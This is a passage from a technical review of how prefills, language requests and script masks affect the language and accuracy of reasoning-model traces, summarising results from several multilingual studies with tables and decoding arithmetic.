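Asking for a language in the trace made almost no difference here. Accuracy moved by about a point at most, and it would probably have moved more if the request had strongly changed how the models reasoned. However, the counts are coarse: a language whose matching rate rose from 5% to 85% would still be under the 90% line, so the request may have had effects that the table does not show.

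### Models released in 2026

*Building Multilingual Bridges*, published in September 2026, reports a more sensitive comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, a small, newer model that Alibaba released in February 2026. The researchers ran the model with and without their phrase. The table shows the share of traces in the prompt's language, averaged over languages other than English.

| Benchmark | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
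|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (MGSM) | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 15.2% | 29.4% |
| Following instructions (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| Physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Questions about culture (Macaron-MCQ) | 12.8% | 13.5% |

The first column is as important as the second because it shows how often the languages matched without the request. On school arithmetic, the request raised the matching rate by only 2.9 points, to 33.9%. It made a large difference only on open-ended writing, where most traces still stayed in another language. On harder mathematics it had no measurable effect.

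Accuracy on harder mathematics, writing, common sense and instruction following changed by less than 3 points. Accuracy on the culture questions fell from 37.0% to 30.2%, which is odd given that the language of the traces hardly changed. The spread between languages also grew, so a few languages may account for most of the drop.

The phrase may be a weak test of what a request can do, because the model has to work out which language the phrase refers to. The researchers also seem to have left the phrase in English, although they translated the prefill they tested alongside it. A request that names the language and is written in it might work better.

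Larger models do better with the same phrase. The researchers added it to every prompt in their main comparison. Command A+, which Cohere trained to reason in the user's language, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were among the strongest models, but neither reasoned in the right language every time.

Closed models are harder to test. Kwon and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because, in October 2025, the companies' APIs did not return the reasoning traces the study needed. Without such traces, a user who asks a closed model to think in Thai and gets a Thai answer cannot tell whether the model reasoned in Thai.

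## Starting the reasoning in the target language

When a prompt only requests a language, the model still generates the first words of the trace, often in the wrong language. With a prefill, a program writes those words in the target language and the model continues from there.

### How a prefill works

Before a reasoning model runs, a program arranges the conversation into one long text divided by special markers. A prefill changes the end of that text:

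1. The program writes a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the question.
2. It writes a marker that opens the model's turn, followed by the marker that opens the trace. Without a prefill, it would stop here.
3. It adds the prefill, such as "D'accord," for French, straight after the trace marker.
4. The model computes the logits for the next token from the whole text and continues until it writes the marker that closes the trace.

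A prefill looks the same in the text as words that the model sampled. In the earlier example, a request to think in French raised the probability of a French opening to 27%, whereas a French prefill makes it 100%. Each French word then makes the next token more likely to be French. After a few sentences, the French that the model has generated does far more than the prefill to keep the trace in French.

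Suppose a trace opens in the target language with probability f, and each sentence carries a risk s of a permanent switch. For a trace of n sentences:

P(whole trace in the target language) = f × (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 0.1% and n is 100, the second factor is about 90%. The request, with f = 27%, would keep about 24% of traces in French, and the prefill would keep about 90%. But if s is 2%, as in the earlier example, only 13% of traces would stay in French even with the prefill. A prefill sets f directly but affects s only through the text that follows from it.

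The model could have written the resulting traces without the prefill, though perhaps rarely. Tam and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, given Spanish versions of the MATH500 problems, began 490 traces with "Okay" and five with "Primero" ("First"). Someone could therefore get a Spanish trace by sampling about a hundred times and keeping the one that began with "Primero". Prefilling that word gives the same kind of trace on the first attempt.

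### Choosing the opening words

Qi and colleagues start the reasoning with the sentence "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into French. GPT-4o mini translated the sentence, as it did their requests, with some loss of precision. The Japanese version is closer to "If requested, I will start thinking in Japanese." Zhao and colleagues use the same sentence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different topic but also uses the sentence, as a routine way to keep traces in the language of the question.

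Tam and colleagues instead use a word or two that the model already tends to start with. They collected each model's traces on questions in each language, counted the opening tokens and chose the most common opening in the target language. On Spanish questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B opened most often with "Okay" (248 traces), followed by "Primero" (224). They found no Telugu opening for QwQ-32B, so they used one from another model.

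This procedure fits the seed words to each model, but some of the results are strange. The Swahili seed for two models is "Ili kup", which means "in order to" followed by the first letters of a verb, so the model has to finish the word. The seed listed for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is "Mama" ("mother"), which is an odd way to start solving a mathematics problem.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) translates "Okay, let me try to figure this out." into the target language. The phrase imitates how reasoning models often start in English, and it doesn't name a language. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) uses a French version, "D'accord, laissez-moi essayer de comprendre", on chat models that have had no further fine-tuning.

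None of these studies compares the openings on the same model and problems. Such a comparison would be useful because the opening words can affect more than the language of the reasoning.

### One model, three benchmarks

Qi and colleagues found that a prefill made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reason in the requested language more often but answer less accurately. Compared with a request for the language, the prefill raised the share of AIME traces in that language from 46.3% to 97.9% and lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. The benchmark has 60 problems from two years of the competition, so the model solved about five fewer per combination of question language and trace language. On GPQA, the share of traces in the requested language rose from 42.3% to 96.6%, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.4%.

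On MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. This is weak evidence that reasoning in the user's language helps, because the request had already produced traces in that language 94.0% of the time, and the prefill could change the language of only a few more.

The prefill worked even in French, which this model had used in only about 4% of its traces on request. With the prefill, it must have used French in at least 77%, because otherwise the average over 11 languages could not have reached 97.9%. This suggests that requests failed mainly because the model wrote the first few words in another language. However, the detector gives each trace a single label, so it could miss a switch near the end.

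A user who needs both a readable trace and a correct answer may still be better off with the prefill. The reported averages imply that the model achieved both in 14.9% to 17.0% of cases with the prefill, and in 0% to 25.5% with the request. The figure for the request would be about 12% if language matching and correctness were independent.

The table gives the results for all six models. Each pair of accuracy figures shows the result with a request, then with the prefill.

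| Model | AIME matching with prefill | AIME accuracy | MGSM matching with prefill | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 86.1% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 93.9% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 97.0% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
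| Skywork-OR1-7B | 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 92.1% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Qi and colleagues write that the prefill raised matching to "well above 90%" at every size, but the smallest models fell short of that. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 80.2% on GPQA.

All six models lost accuracy on AIME, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But part of the loss may come from traces that hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens per response, especially in languages such as Telugu.

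### Other ways to force the language

Yong and colleagues compared a prefill with three alternatives on the s1 models, which are versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning examples. Left alone, these models reason almost entirely in English. The alternatives were:

- **Translated "Wait":** when the model finishes reasoning in English, the program adds the word for "wait" in the target language, which prompts the model to continue.
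- **Translated system message:** the standing instructions are in the target language and tell the model to think and answer only in that language.
- **Combined:** the program uses the system message, the prefill and the translated "Wait" together.

The prefill condition also included the translated "Wait", so it did not test the opening words alone. The table shows MGSM results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The four lower-resource languages, which have less text available for training, are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The seven higher-resource languages include English.

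| Method | Compliance | Accuracy, higher-resource languages | Accuracy, lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 0.0% | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| Translated "Wait" | 19.4% | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| Translated system message | 47.7% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| Prefill | 96.2% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| Combined | 98.6% | 90.5% | 73.4% |

Yong and colleagues describe compliance as a share of tokens, but their figures for individual languages are all multiples of 0.4%, as they would be if each of the 250 traces had a single label. Such labels would understate the effect of the translated "Wait", because a trace with a long English part and a short German part would count as English, even though a German reader could follow the end of it.

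The prefill did not lower accuracy for the higher-resource languages on these easy problems. For the other languages, accuracy fell by about 5 points with the prefill alone and by 7 with the combined method. Adding the system message helped the 7-billion-parameter model more. Its compliance rose from 89.8% with the prefill alone to 96.0% with the combined method, while accuracy hardly changed (69.5% and 69.9%). A developer who can use a prefill therefore has good reason to try adding a translated system message.

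Reasoning in the lower-resource languages also used more tokens. With the prefill, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 6,913 tokens for Telugu and 1,150 for Chinese. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,654 for Swahili. Many of its Swahili traces were probably cut off by the limit of about 8,000 thinking tokens, which may partly explain its low accuracy in that language.

Yong and colleagues also used the combined method to test the 14-billion-parameter model on every combination of question language and reasoning language. On Swahili questions, the model scored 44.4% when reasoning in Swahili and 59.6% when reasoning in English. On the English versions of the same questions, it scored 84.0% when reasoning in Swahili. Much of its difficulty with Swahili therefore came from understanding the questions.

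This suggests that a Swahili speaker who wants a readable trace could translate the question into English and then force the model to reason in Swahili. The translation would have to be accurate, and Yong and colleagues do not report how often the trace stayed in Swahili when the question was in English.

### How far size closes the gap

Tam and colleagues tested four models on MATH500, with the problems machine-translated into seven languages. They prefilled the trace in either English or the language of the question, and also ran the models with no prefill. The table shows the results for Japanese and Swahili.

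| Model | Question language | English prefill | No prefill | Target-language prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Japanese | 74.6% | 61.2% | 32.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Japanese | 85.2% | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Japanese | 90.2% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Japanese | 89.4% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Swahili | 37.0% | 27.3% | 3.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Swahili | 52.4% | 39.8% | 14.6% |
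| QwQ-32B | Swahili | 67.8% | 68.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Swahili | 72.4% | 72.8% | 29.6% |

For Japanese, the gap between the two prefills shrinks from 42.0 points in the smallest model to 2.8 in QwQ-32B. For Swahili, the largest gap is 42.8 points, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two strongest models. A developer cannot assume that a large model, or one that does well in Japanese, will reason well in Swahili.

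Without a prefill, the two larger models usually reasoned in English anyway, so an English prefill changed little. In the smaller models, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points. For users who don't need to read the trace, prefilling a single English word may be an easy way to improve accuracy.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, the models with 32 billion parameters lost about a third of their accuracy on the hard AIME problems, and the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%. But in percentage points, the model that lost the most was Skywork-OR1-32B, which had the highest accuracy to begin with.

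Results differ on general-knowledge questions. Tam and colleagues used a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Averaged over the four models, the English prefill beat the target-language one by 2.9 points for Chinese, 5.1 for Spanish, 6.4 for Korean, 6.8 for Japanese and 13.6 for Swahili. Switching from the English to the Swahili prefill lowered QwQ-32B's score from 59.8% to 23.8%, even though it had done fairly well on Swahili mathematics. The same switch raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 61.1% to 62.2%, though it had done badly on Swahili mathematics.

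Guessing would give about 25% on these questions, so QwQ-32B's score looks more like a breakdown than weaker reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report a clearer case on the same kind of questions. When they prefilled R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Swahili, it answered only 4% correctly, so most of its runs must have failed to give a usable answer.

Their largest model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is the main exception to the trade-off between matching and accuracy. With the prefill instead of a request, its accuracy rose in nine of 15 languages and fell in four. The share of sentences in Bengali went from 1% to 91%, and accuracy in that language rose from 51% to 62%. In Yoruba, accuracy fell from 40% to 36%. So a large model may lose no accuracy on knowledge questions, even in languages where smaller models do.

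Other results in the same study are harder to interpret. With the prefill, Qwen3-32B gained 13 points in Portuguese and lost 13 in French, two closely related languages with plenty of training data. These swings probably come more from how the model ended its answers, or from noise, than from its command of French.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The penalty seems to occur mainly in long reasoning. Tam and colleagues also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with its reasoning mode off and put the prefill at the start of the response. In that setup, the English prefill beat the Japanese one by 0.8 points, compared with 7.6 when reasoning was on.

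| Question language | Gain from reasoning, English prefill | Gain from reasoning, target-language prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 8.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Korean | 9.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Spanish | 10.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Chinese | 6.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Japanese | 7.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Telugu | 5.8 points | 0.1 points |

Forcing this model to reason in Telugu gave Telugu speakers a long trace to read but almost no more correct answers than they got without a trace, while Russian speakers got the full benefit of reasoning in Russian.

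### The seed word as a confound

Some of the accuracy loss may come from the opening word rather than the language. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 22.2 points lower with the Spanish prefill than with the English one, but only 0.6 points lower with the Korean prefill, even though there is far more Spanish text online than Korean.

Tam and colleagues' counts of reasoning steps suggest a reason. They used one model to divide the traces into steps and another to classify each step. On English problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 7.27 checking steps per trace after an English opening, 5.34 after a Russian one and 0.34 after a Spanish one. "Primero" may lead the model into a short, textbook-style solution, while "Okay" leads it into a longer one in which it checks its work.

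The other seed words fit this idea only partly. With the Chinese "hmm" and the Russian "okay", the same model scored 5.2 and 19.0 points lower than with the English prefill. With the Korean, Spanish and Japanese words, which all mean "first", it scored 28.2 to 42.0 points lower. But the 14-billion-parameter model's Chinese and Korean openings also mean "first", and they barely lowered its score. Testing several openings in each language would settle the matter. Until someone does, the gaps on MATH500 are better read as effects of particular prefills than as effects of thinking in Spanish or Japanese.

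Tam and colleagues propose a more ambitious explanation, that languages activate culturally embedded ways of solving problems. Chinese prefills correlated with dividing a problem into smaller goals (r = 0.50) and with checking results (r = 0.41). English prefills correlated with working backward from the answer (r = 0.34), and Swahili prefills correlated negatively with dividing a problem into smaller goals (r = −0.35).

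These correlations do not show that the language caused the habits, as the researchers acknowledge. Trace length and training data are both simpler explanations than culture. The researchers counted steps, not shares of steps, so counts for several habits will tend to be higher in languages where the models write longer traces. Chinese is also a hub language, in which these models have probably seen more examples of long reasoning.

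### Toxicity and cultural questions

Changing the language of the trace could also change how a model handles harmful requests. Tam and colleagues took 2,000 real user prompts that had triggered OpenAI's moderation filter, translated them, and measured how often the models' responses were toxic.

They conclude that reasoning outside the hub languages reduces toxicity, but their averages over the four models do not support this as a general rule. The toxic share was higher with the target-language prefill than with the English one in Russian (16.1% versus 11.5%), Spanish, Swahili and Telugu, and lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In every language except Russian, the difference was 1 percentage point or less.

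The conclusion fits QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B better. In these two models, English reasoning reportedly raised toxicity by 1 to 3.5 points in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Because a prefill could raise or lower toxicity, a developer who adds one should repeat safety tests in the languages it covers.

To test cultural knowledge, Tam and colleagues used CulturalBench-Hard, which asks about customs and daily life in 30 countries and regions. They left the questions in English and changed only the prefill, such as "Baiklah" for Indonesia and "Órale" for Mexico. They report that the local-language prefill raised average scores by 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania.

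The larger gain, 2.9 points in Oceania, is unlikely to be an effect of language, because the only Oceanian countries on the list of prefills are Australia and New Zealand, and the local prefill for both is "Okay", the same as the English prefill. If two runs with the same opening can differ by 2.9 points, a gain of 1.0 in Southern Europe means little. These results are poor evidence that a model knows more about a culture when it reasons in the local language.

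### When the trace still changes language

A prefill controls only the start of the trace, and some traces later switch to another language. Which language they switch to depends on the target language. In Yong and colleagues' tests of the 32-billion-parameter model, 20.4% of traces with a Thai prefill came out as Chinese and 2.0% as English, while 8.4% of traces with a Swahili prefill came out as English. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 43.6% of traces with a Swahili prefill came out as English, and the combined method reduced that to 18.4%.

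Japanese prefills in particular can lead to reasoning in Chinese. When Tam and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B Japanese questions and a Japanese prefill, 75.0% of the traces were in Japanese and 14.8% in Chinese. With English questions and the same prefill, 75.2% were in Chinese. The model's accuracy on the English questions was 64.8%, close to the 67.8% it scored with a Chinese prefill, as one would expect if it was mostly reasoning in Chinese. The Japanese prefill was one short word, まず ("first"), which may have been too weak when nothing else in the context was Japanese. A full sentence might work better.

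The prefill まず is itself hiragana, so every trace that starts with it would pass Jinnai's test, which requires only one hiragana character, whatever language follows. Anyone who measures the effect of a prefill should remove it before running the detector.

Zhao and colleagues measured language sentence by sentence and found that partial drift can be common even in a large model. With the prefill, Qwen3-32B wrote only 42% of its sentences in Spanish on Spanish questions, 40% in Italian on Italian questions and 50% in French on French questions. The figure was 91% for Swahili and Yoruba. Shared script cannot explain the difference, because all five languages use Latin letters.

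*Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (2025) reports that, apart from English, smaller models produce more text in the wrong language as the target moves from high-resource to low-resource languages. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3-32B. One possible explanation is that Qwen3-32B switches easily between English and the major European languages because it handles all of them well, while smaller models switch out of Swahili because they cannot keep writing in it.

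If the reasoning drifts into another language, the program can repeat the prefill. It can check the language every few sentences, delete the first sentence in the wrong language and add a few words in the right one. Adding the translated "Wait" is a simple form of this, though the program does it only when the model is about to stop reasoning. Repeated prefills would keep more of the trace in the target language, but could also interrupt the reasoning more often.

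### Who can use a prefill

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use a prefill, because they control all the text the model reads. They can also control where the trace ends. Liu and colleagues cut traces short by adding the closing marker, followed by the first words of an answer. A developer could use the same technique to start the answer in the user's language.

With a hosted model, the provider's software assembles the text, so a prefill works only if that software continues the model's unfinished turn instead of rejecting the request or starting a new turn. The software must also put the developer's words inside the trace. If it puts them after the closing marker, they will affect the language of the answer but not of the reasoning.

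Some hosts of open models let users prefill the reasoning. Tam and colleagues, for example, ran QwQ-32B through the hosting company Together.ai and controlled the start of its traces. Whether an open model can be prefilled may therefore depend on the host.

When a closed model's reasoning trace is hidden, checking whether a prefill worked is as hard as checking whether a request worked. Even a summary in Thai would not show that the model reasoned in Thai, since a provider can produce a Thai summary of English reasoning.

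Providers can change these rules with each model or software version, so a developer should check the current documentation and then test whether prefilling works by prefilling a distinctive half-sentence in the target language and seeing whether the returned trace completes it. If the trace starts with a new sentence instead, or the half-sentence appears in the answer, the prefill has not reached the reasoning. The developer can then either request the language in the prompt or use an open model.

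## Blocking tokens from other scripts

A prefill fixes the first words of a trace, but the model can still change language later. A mask applies at every step, so a model restricted to Chinese characters cannot write English words anywhere in the trace.

### The procedure

Masking takes some preparation, which a developer does once for each vocabulary, and a small change to the loop that generates text:

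1. Tag every token in the vocabulary with the script of its characters.
2. Exempt the tokens that text in any language may need: digits, spaces, punctuation, mathematical symbols, code and control tokens.
3. At each step of the trace, set the logits of all other tokens outside the permitted scripts to minus infinity.
4. Apply softmax, which renormalizes the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw the next token.
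5. When the model writes the marker that closes the trace, lift the mask and let it answer in any script.

The marker that closes the reasoning is a control token, so a mask that blocked control tokens would keep the model reasoning until it ran out of space. Many programs also discard all but the most probable tokens before sampling. If they do this before masking, every remaining token may be forbidden, leaving none to sample.

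Wang and colleagues lift the mask for the answer because models mostly answer in the user's language anyway. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) instead constrains the answer and leaves the reasoning free, but it describes two cases that also matter here. A model may skip the reasoning trace and answer directly, so a program that waits for the trace's closing marker before lifting the script mask would leave it on for the whole answer. Or the model may use up its tokens while still reasoning and never answer.

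### Tagging the vocabulary

Kwon and Park (2026), in *CHERRY*, describe a tagging scheme for a small Korean model. The model's vocabulary builds on an older multilingual one that contains 2,015 tokens written entirely in foreign scripts, including 839 in Chinese characters and 729 in Cyrillic. They sort every token into one of 13 clusters by the Unicode script of its characters. The program never blocks five of the clusters: code and symbols (5,871 tokens), digits, whitespace, control tokens, and neutral tokens that mix scripts. Each request can list the scripts it permits, so one copy of the model can serve users with different needs.

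The mask adds 11.2 microseconds per token, less than 0.25% of the time the model takes to produce one. But the evidence that it works is limited. On two prompts meant to elicit Chinese, the model wrote no Chinese characters even without the mask. Kwon and Park therefore allowed only Latin script on a Korean prompt, and the number of Korean characters in the output fell from 46 to 9. Python code remained intact under a Korean mask. Kwon and Park did not test whether masking changes the accuracy of reasoning.

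A simpler scheme comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, sort tokens into four families by applying rules in order. A token with any Chinese or Japanese character goes into one family, and a token with only Latin letters and symbols goes into another. Tokens with only symbols form a third family, and everything else goes into the last. The 151,936 tokens of the Qwen3 vocabulary divide as follows:

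| Family | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 94,666 | 62.3% |
| Chinese and Japanese | 27,658 | 18.2% |
| All other scripts | 19,257 | 12.7% |
| Symbols | 10,355 | 6.8% |

These families are too coarse for many purposes, such as keeping a Japanese trace from turning into Chinese or a Thai trace from turning into Arabic.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Some tokens do not contain a whole character, so they have no obvious script. UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes, uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. Many tokenizers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge pieces that often occur together. As *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains, the intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary after each merge, so a token can hold just two of a character's three bytes.

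Models use single-byte tokens for characters that have no token of their own. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that the bytes outside basic English text make up about 0.2% of Qwen3.8's training tokens. They mostly spell rare Chinese characters, less common Korean syllables, emoji, and scripts the vocabulary does not cover. The share would be far higher in a trace written in one of these uncovered scripts.

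Exempting these byte fragments from the mask lets some forbidden characters through. All nine Korean characters that remained in Kwon and Park's test came from exempted fragments. Blocking the fragments is worse, because the model can then no longer write any character in the target language that it has to assemble from them.

Zhang and colleagues infer the family of a fragment from its bytes where they can. This works well for Chinese, because nearly all characters that start with one of the bytes E4 to E9 are Chinese. A byte from the middle of a character is harder to classify, because it could belong to almost any script. When the family is unclear, they treat the fragment as a symbol and never block it. A mask for Hindi alone would also have trouble with first bytes, because characters in Hindi, Bengali and Thai all begin with the byte E0. Li and colleagues, who needed to separate only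 Chinese from English, look for specific pairs of tokens that together form a Chinese character. A stricter program could track each unfinished character and permit only the bytes that complete it in an allowed script.

### The arithmetic of a single step

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the mask as a list of numbers added to the logits, 0 for each permitted token and minus infinity for each forbidden one. After softmax, the new probability q of a permitted token v is:

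q(v | context) = p_θ(v | context) / Z

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking. Suppose three permitted tokens had probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and forbidden tokens had the other 90%. Z is then 10%, so masking multiplies each permitted probability by ten, giving 60%, 30% and 10%, and the ratios between them stay the same.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the masked step departs from the model's own distribution:

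KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) ln[q(v) / p(v)] = ln(1/Z)

The ratio q(v)/p(v) is 1/Z for every permitted token, so the sum reduces to ln(1/Z). If Z is 10%, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. In the earlier example, in which the Chinese word for "so" had a probability of 27%, it is about 1.3 nats. If the permitted tokens hold 99% of the probability, it is about 0.01 nats.

A large departure can still produce a good token. Zhang and colleagues looked at points in translation where Qwen3-8B had a token from the wrong language among its candidates. The wrong token was the most probable one 56.7% of the time, and in those cases greedy decoding would not have prevented the error. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time, so a mask would usually have promoted a token that already ranked highly. A trace that has been in English for several paragraphs could be a harder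 case.

### Masked traces and the model's own distribution

A mask does not produce the traces that the model would have written if it had happened to stay in the permitted script, because it does not account for how each token changes what is likely later.

Suppose a model opens its Chinese traces with either "first" or "hmm", each half the time. After "first" it stays in Chinese to the end in 90% of traces, and after "hmm" in only 10%. Now compare the all-Chinese traces that the model writes freely with those it writes under a mask:

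| Opening | All traces, no mask | All-Chinese traces, no mask | Traces with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| "Hmm" | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Both openings are in Chinese, so the mask does not change their probabilities. Half of the masked traces begin with an opening after which the model would nearly always have switched to English, and the mask makes it continue in Chinese.

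The general case follows from the formula for a single step. Let p(y) be the probability that the unmasked model writes a particular permitted trace y of n tokens, and let Z_t be the permitted share at step t. Then:

probability among the model's own permitted traces = p(y) / P(a trace is permitted)

probability under a mask = p(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

The first divisor is the same for every trace, but the second varies. It is smallest when the permitted tokens often had little total probability, so masking gives the largest boost to traces in which the model was most likely to switch scripts.

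Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a simpler constraint in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time without constraints. They then masked its output to allow only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1. The model could still choose either digit first, but after a 0 the mask forced the rest of 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

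*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the same example for a model that picks each digit at random. All 17 permitted strings should then be equally likely, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. A script mask is less restrictive in one respect, because many Chinese tokens are always available to continue a Chinese trace. The model is not forced into a single ending, though it may have to continue in a language it handles less well.

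Park and colleagues also give the exact correction. The program should weight each permitted token by the probability that the model, continuing freely from that token, would stay within the constraint:

correct probability of v ∝ p_θ(v | context) × c(context, v)

In the Chinese example, c is 0.9 for "first" and 0.1 for "hmm", which restores the 90% and 10%. Plain masking in effect sets c to 1 for every permitted token. Computing c exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a trace of thousands of tokens.

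Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by drawing complete outputs and discarding any that break the rule, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes. The remaining outputs occur in the right proportions, but the method can be impractically slow. If the permitted tokens hold 99% of the probability at each of 2,000 steps, only one trace in about 540 million stays within the script. In that case, masking would need only one attempt and, because Z is the same at every step, would still give the correct distribution.

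Some compromises exist, but they suit other kinds of constraint better. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c with each sample. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this becomes about as slow as rejection sampling when there are very many ways to break the rule, as there are here, because a long trace can leave its script at any word. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate c from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per constraint. On database queries and logical formulas, it brought the distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, and took at most 25% longer. But most of the small model's inputs describe the current position in a grammar, and a fixed script mask permits the same tokens at every position, so the model would have little useful information apart from the next token itself.

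### Logic puzzles under a script mask

Wang and colleagues tested masking on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The puzzles had two to eight characters and came in six languages. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, attempted them with no mask and with masks that permitted one or more scripts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

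| Puzzle language | No mask | Own script only | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

Allowing only Latin script raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, allowing only the puzzle's own script gave about the same accuracy as no mask. Allowing only Chinese characters lowered accuracy by 26 points on English puzzles and 19 points on French ones, and allowing only Latin script lowered it by 10 points on Chinese ones.

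Wang and colleagues write that the native script consistently gave the lowest accuracy for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Their figures clearly support this only for Hindi. For Arabic, the native script was lowest by 2 points on average, and for Japanese it did slightly better than either no mask or Chinese characters alone.

The last column shows each model's Hindi results with a mask that allowed Devanagari (the Hindi script), Latin and Han tokens.

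| Model | No mask | Devanagari only | Latin only | Relative gain, Latin only | All three scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 33% | 3% | 71% | 115% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39% | 5% | 60% | 54% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32% | 6% | 46% | 44% | 47% |

A mask that permits all three scripts doubled the largest model's accuracy and accounted for the smallest model's entire gain, even though it should block very little, since the models mostly reason in Hindi, English or Chinese. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than forcing the models into English. Unfinished traces cannot explain all of it, because only about 26% of the largest model's Hindi traces failed to reach an answer without a mask, while its accuracy rose by 33 points. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, permitting both Latin and Han changed average accuracy by at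 most a point, as expected of a mask that blocks little.

One possible cause is how the mask treats partial characters. If it blocked fragments that the models need to write Devanagari, a trace with all three scripts permitted would turn to English or Chinese much as if Hindi were forbidden. This would also help explain why accuracy fell to 5% with Devanagari alone, far below the models' accuracy when they were free to mix. This is speculation, but counting how many Hindi letters each model can still write under the mask would test it. Until then, the 5% is weak evidence that these models cannot reason in Hindi.

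The Arabic results contain a similar oddity. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 35% of the puzzles without a mask, 45% when limited to Chinese characters, and 81% when allowed both Arabic and Chinese characters. This is a large exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that adding the puzzle's own script to Latin or Han gives worse results.

### Chinese-only mathematics

To test whether switching languages helps a model reason, Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the Chinese version of MATH500 and used a mask to block English tokens throughout. Because formulas need Latin letters, the program also had a mathematics mode, which began at an opening bracket and ended at the matching closing one. This rule would also treat an English remark in parentheses as mathematics.

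Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, from 90.6% to about 85%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test across problems gave p = 0.0017, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under greedy decoding, the mask should have no effect on a trace that would have stayed in Chinese anyway, so the losses must come from the 77.4% of problems (about 387) on which the model normally switched. The net loss is 7% of those problems.

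Some of the blocked words were useful. In one trace, the model wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. Of the two Chinese alternatives, one can also mean "meaningless" and the other can suggest that a definition is still to come. "Undefined" is also one token, while each alternative is two.

But Li and colleagues recognize that a hard constraint may itself lower accuracy. The mask prevents the model from using English and also overrides its preferred token at every attempted switch, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A useful control would block a similar number of preferred Chinese tokens. If accuracy fell by as much, losing English would explain little of the original drop.

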